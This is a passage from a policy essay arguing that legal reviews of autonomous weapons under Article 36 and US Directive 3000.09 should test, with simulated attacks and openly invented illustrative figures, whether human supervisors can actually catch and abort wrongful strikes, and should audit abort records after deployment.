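Such a test could be part of the weapons review that Additional Protocol I already requires. Article 36 requires each state party that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a full one before forces use it.

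Margulies complained that a weapon passes this kind of review if it has any lawful use. That standard has some basis, since a review can't foresee every attack and precautions usually depend on decisions made on the day. But by the time a commander gets the weapon, its designers have largely decided what the operator can see and how late an attack can be aborted. The words "in some circumstances" also allow a reviewer to approve a weapon with conditions, such as "only with a working link" or "no more than two drones per operator". Because Article 36 covers *methods* as well as weapons, a state could also review how its officers use targeting software, even if the software is not a weapon.

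Suppose reviewers run 600 simulated attacks with ordinary crews. In 60 of them, they plant an error that would make the weapon strike a civilian object. They then compare four arrangements. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Wrong strikes, out of 60 | Correct attacks lost, out of 540 |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 60 | 0 |
| One operator per drone | 36 | 11 |
| One operator for ten drones | 55 | 10 |
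| No supervisor, narrower target profile | 30 | 60 |

One operator per drone prevents 24 of the 60 wrong strikes, or 40%, but because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 29% to 53%. An operator with ten drones prevents only 5, or 8%, with a plausible range of 4% to 18%. The ranges don't overlap, so the trial is large enough to show that the two arrangements differ, although both nominally keep a human in control. The narrower profile prevents more wrong strikes than either but also stops more lawful attacks. Reviewers could then try combining it with one operator per drone.

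They should also time the operators, from the moment the error becomes visible until the abort command takes effect. The average time can mislead, because if operators need 10 seconds on average and the window for intervention is also 10 seconds, roughly half will be too late. If nine in ten abort within 18 seconds, the review could restrict the weapon to attacks that leave a window of at least 18 seconds. The operators should work at wartime pace, with long shifts and a jammed link in some trials, and they shouldn't be the manufacturer's best people.

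Once the weapon is in use, the reviewers need records of aborted strikes that show when the problem became visible, when and why the operator reacted, and whether the decision proved right. The attentive supervisor in the earlier calculation intervened 31 times in 1,000 attacks. If an army expected that many from its trials but recorded only two in 1,000 wartime attacks, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The weapon may be making fewer mistakes than in the trials, or tired operators may have stopped checking. Examining a sample of strikes that nobody aborted would help the reviewers tell which.

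Software also changes after the review. An update could make the weapon more accurate but give the operator less time to act, so the earlier results would no longer apply. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, but not when the same weapon gets fewer operators.

Few states are known to have formal procedures for weapons reviews, and they rarely publish the results. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew how long operators need to react could stage attacks that leave them less time. But a state could publish its test method without its scores. The group drafting the new instrument could ask states to do this in 2027 and 2028, even if governments never agree on one form of control. The instrument could let each state choose its own form of control, as Russia wants, and still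 require each state to test whether its choice works.
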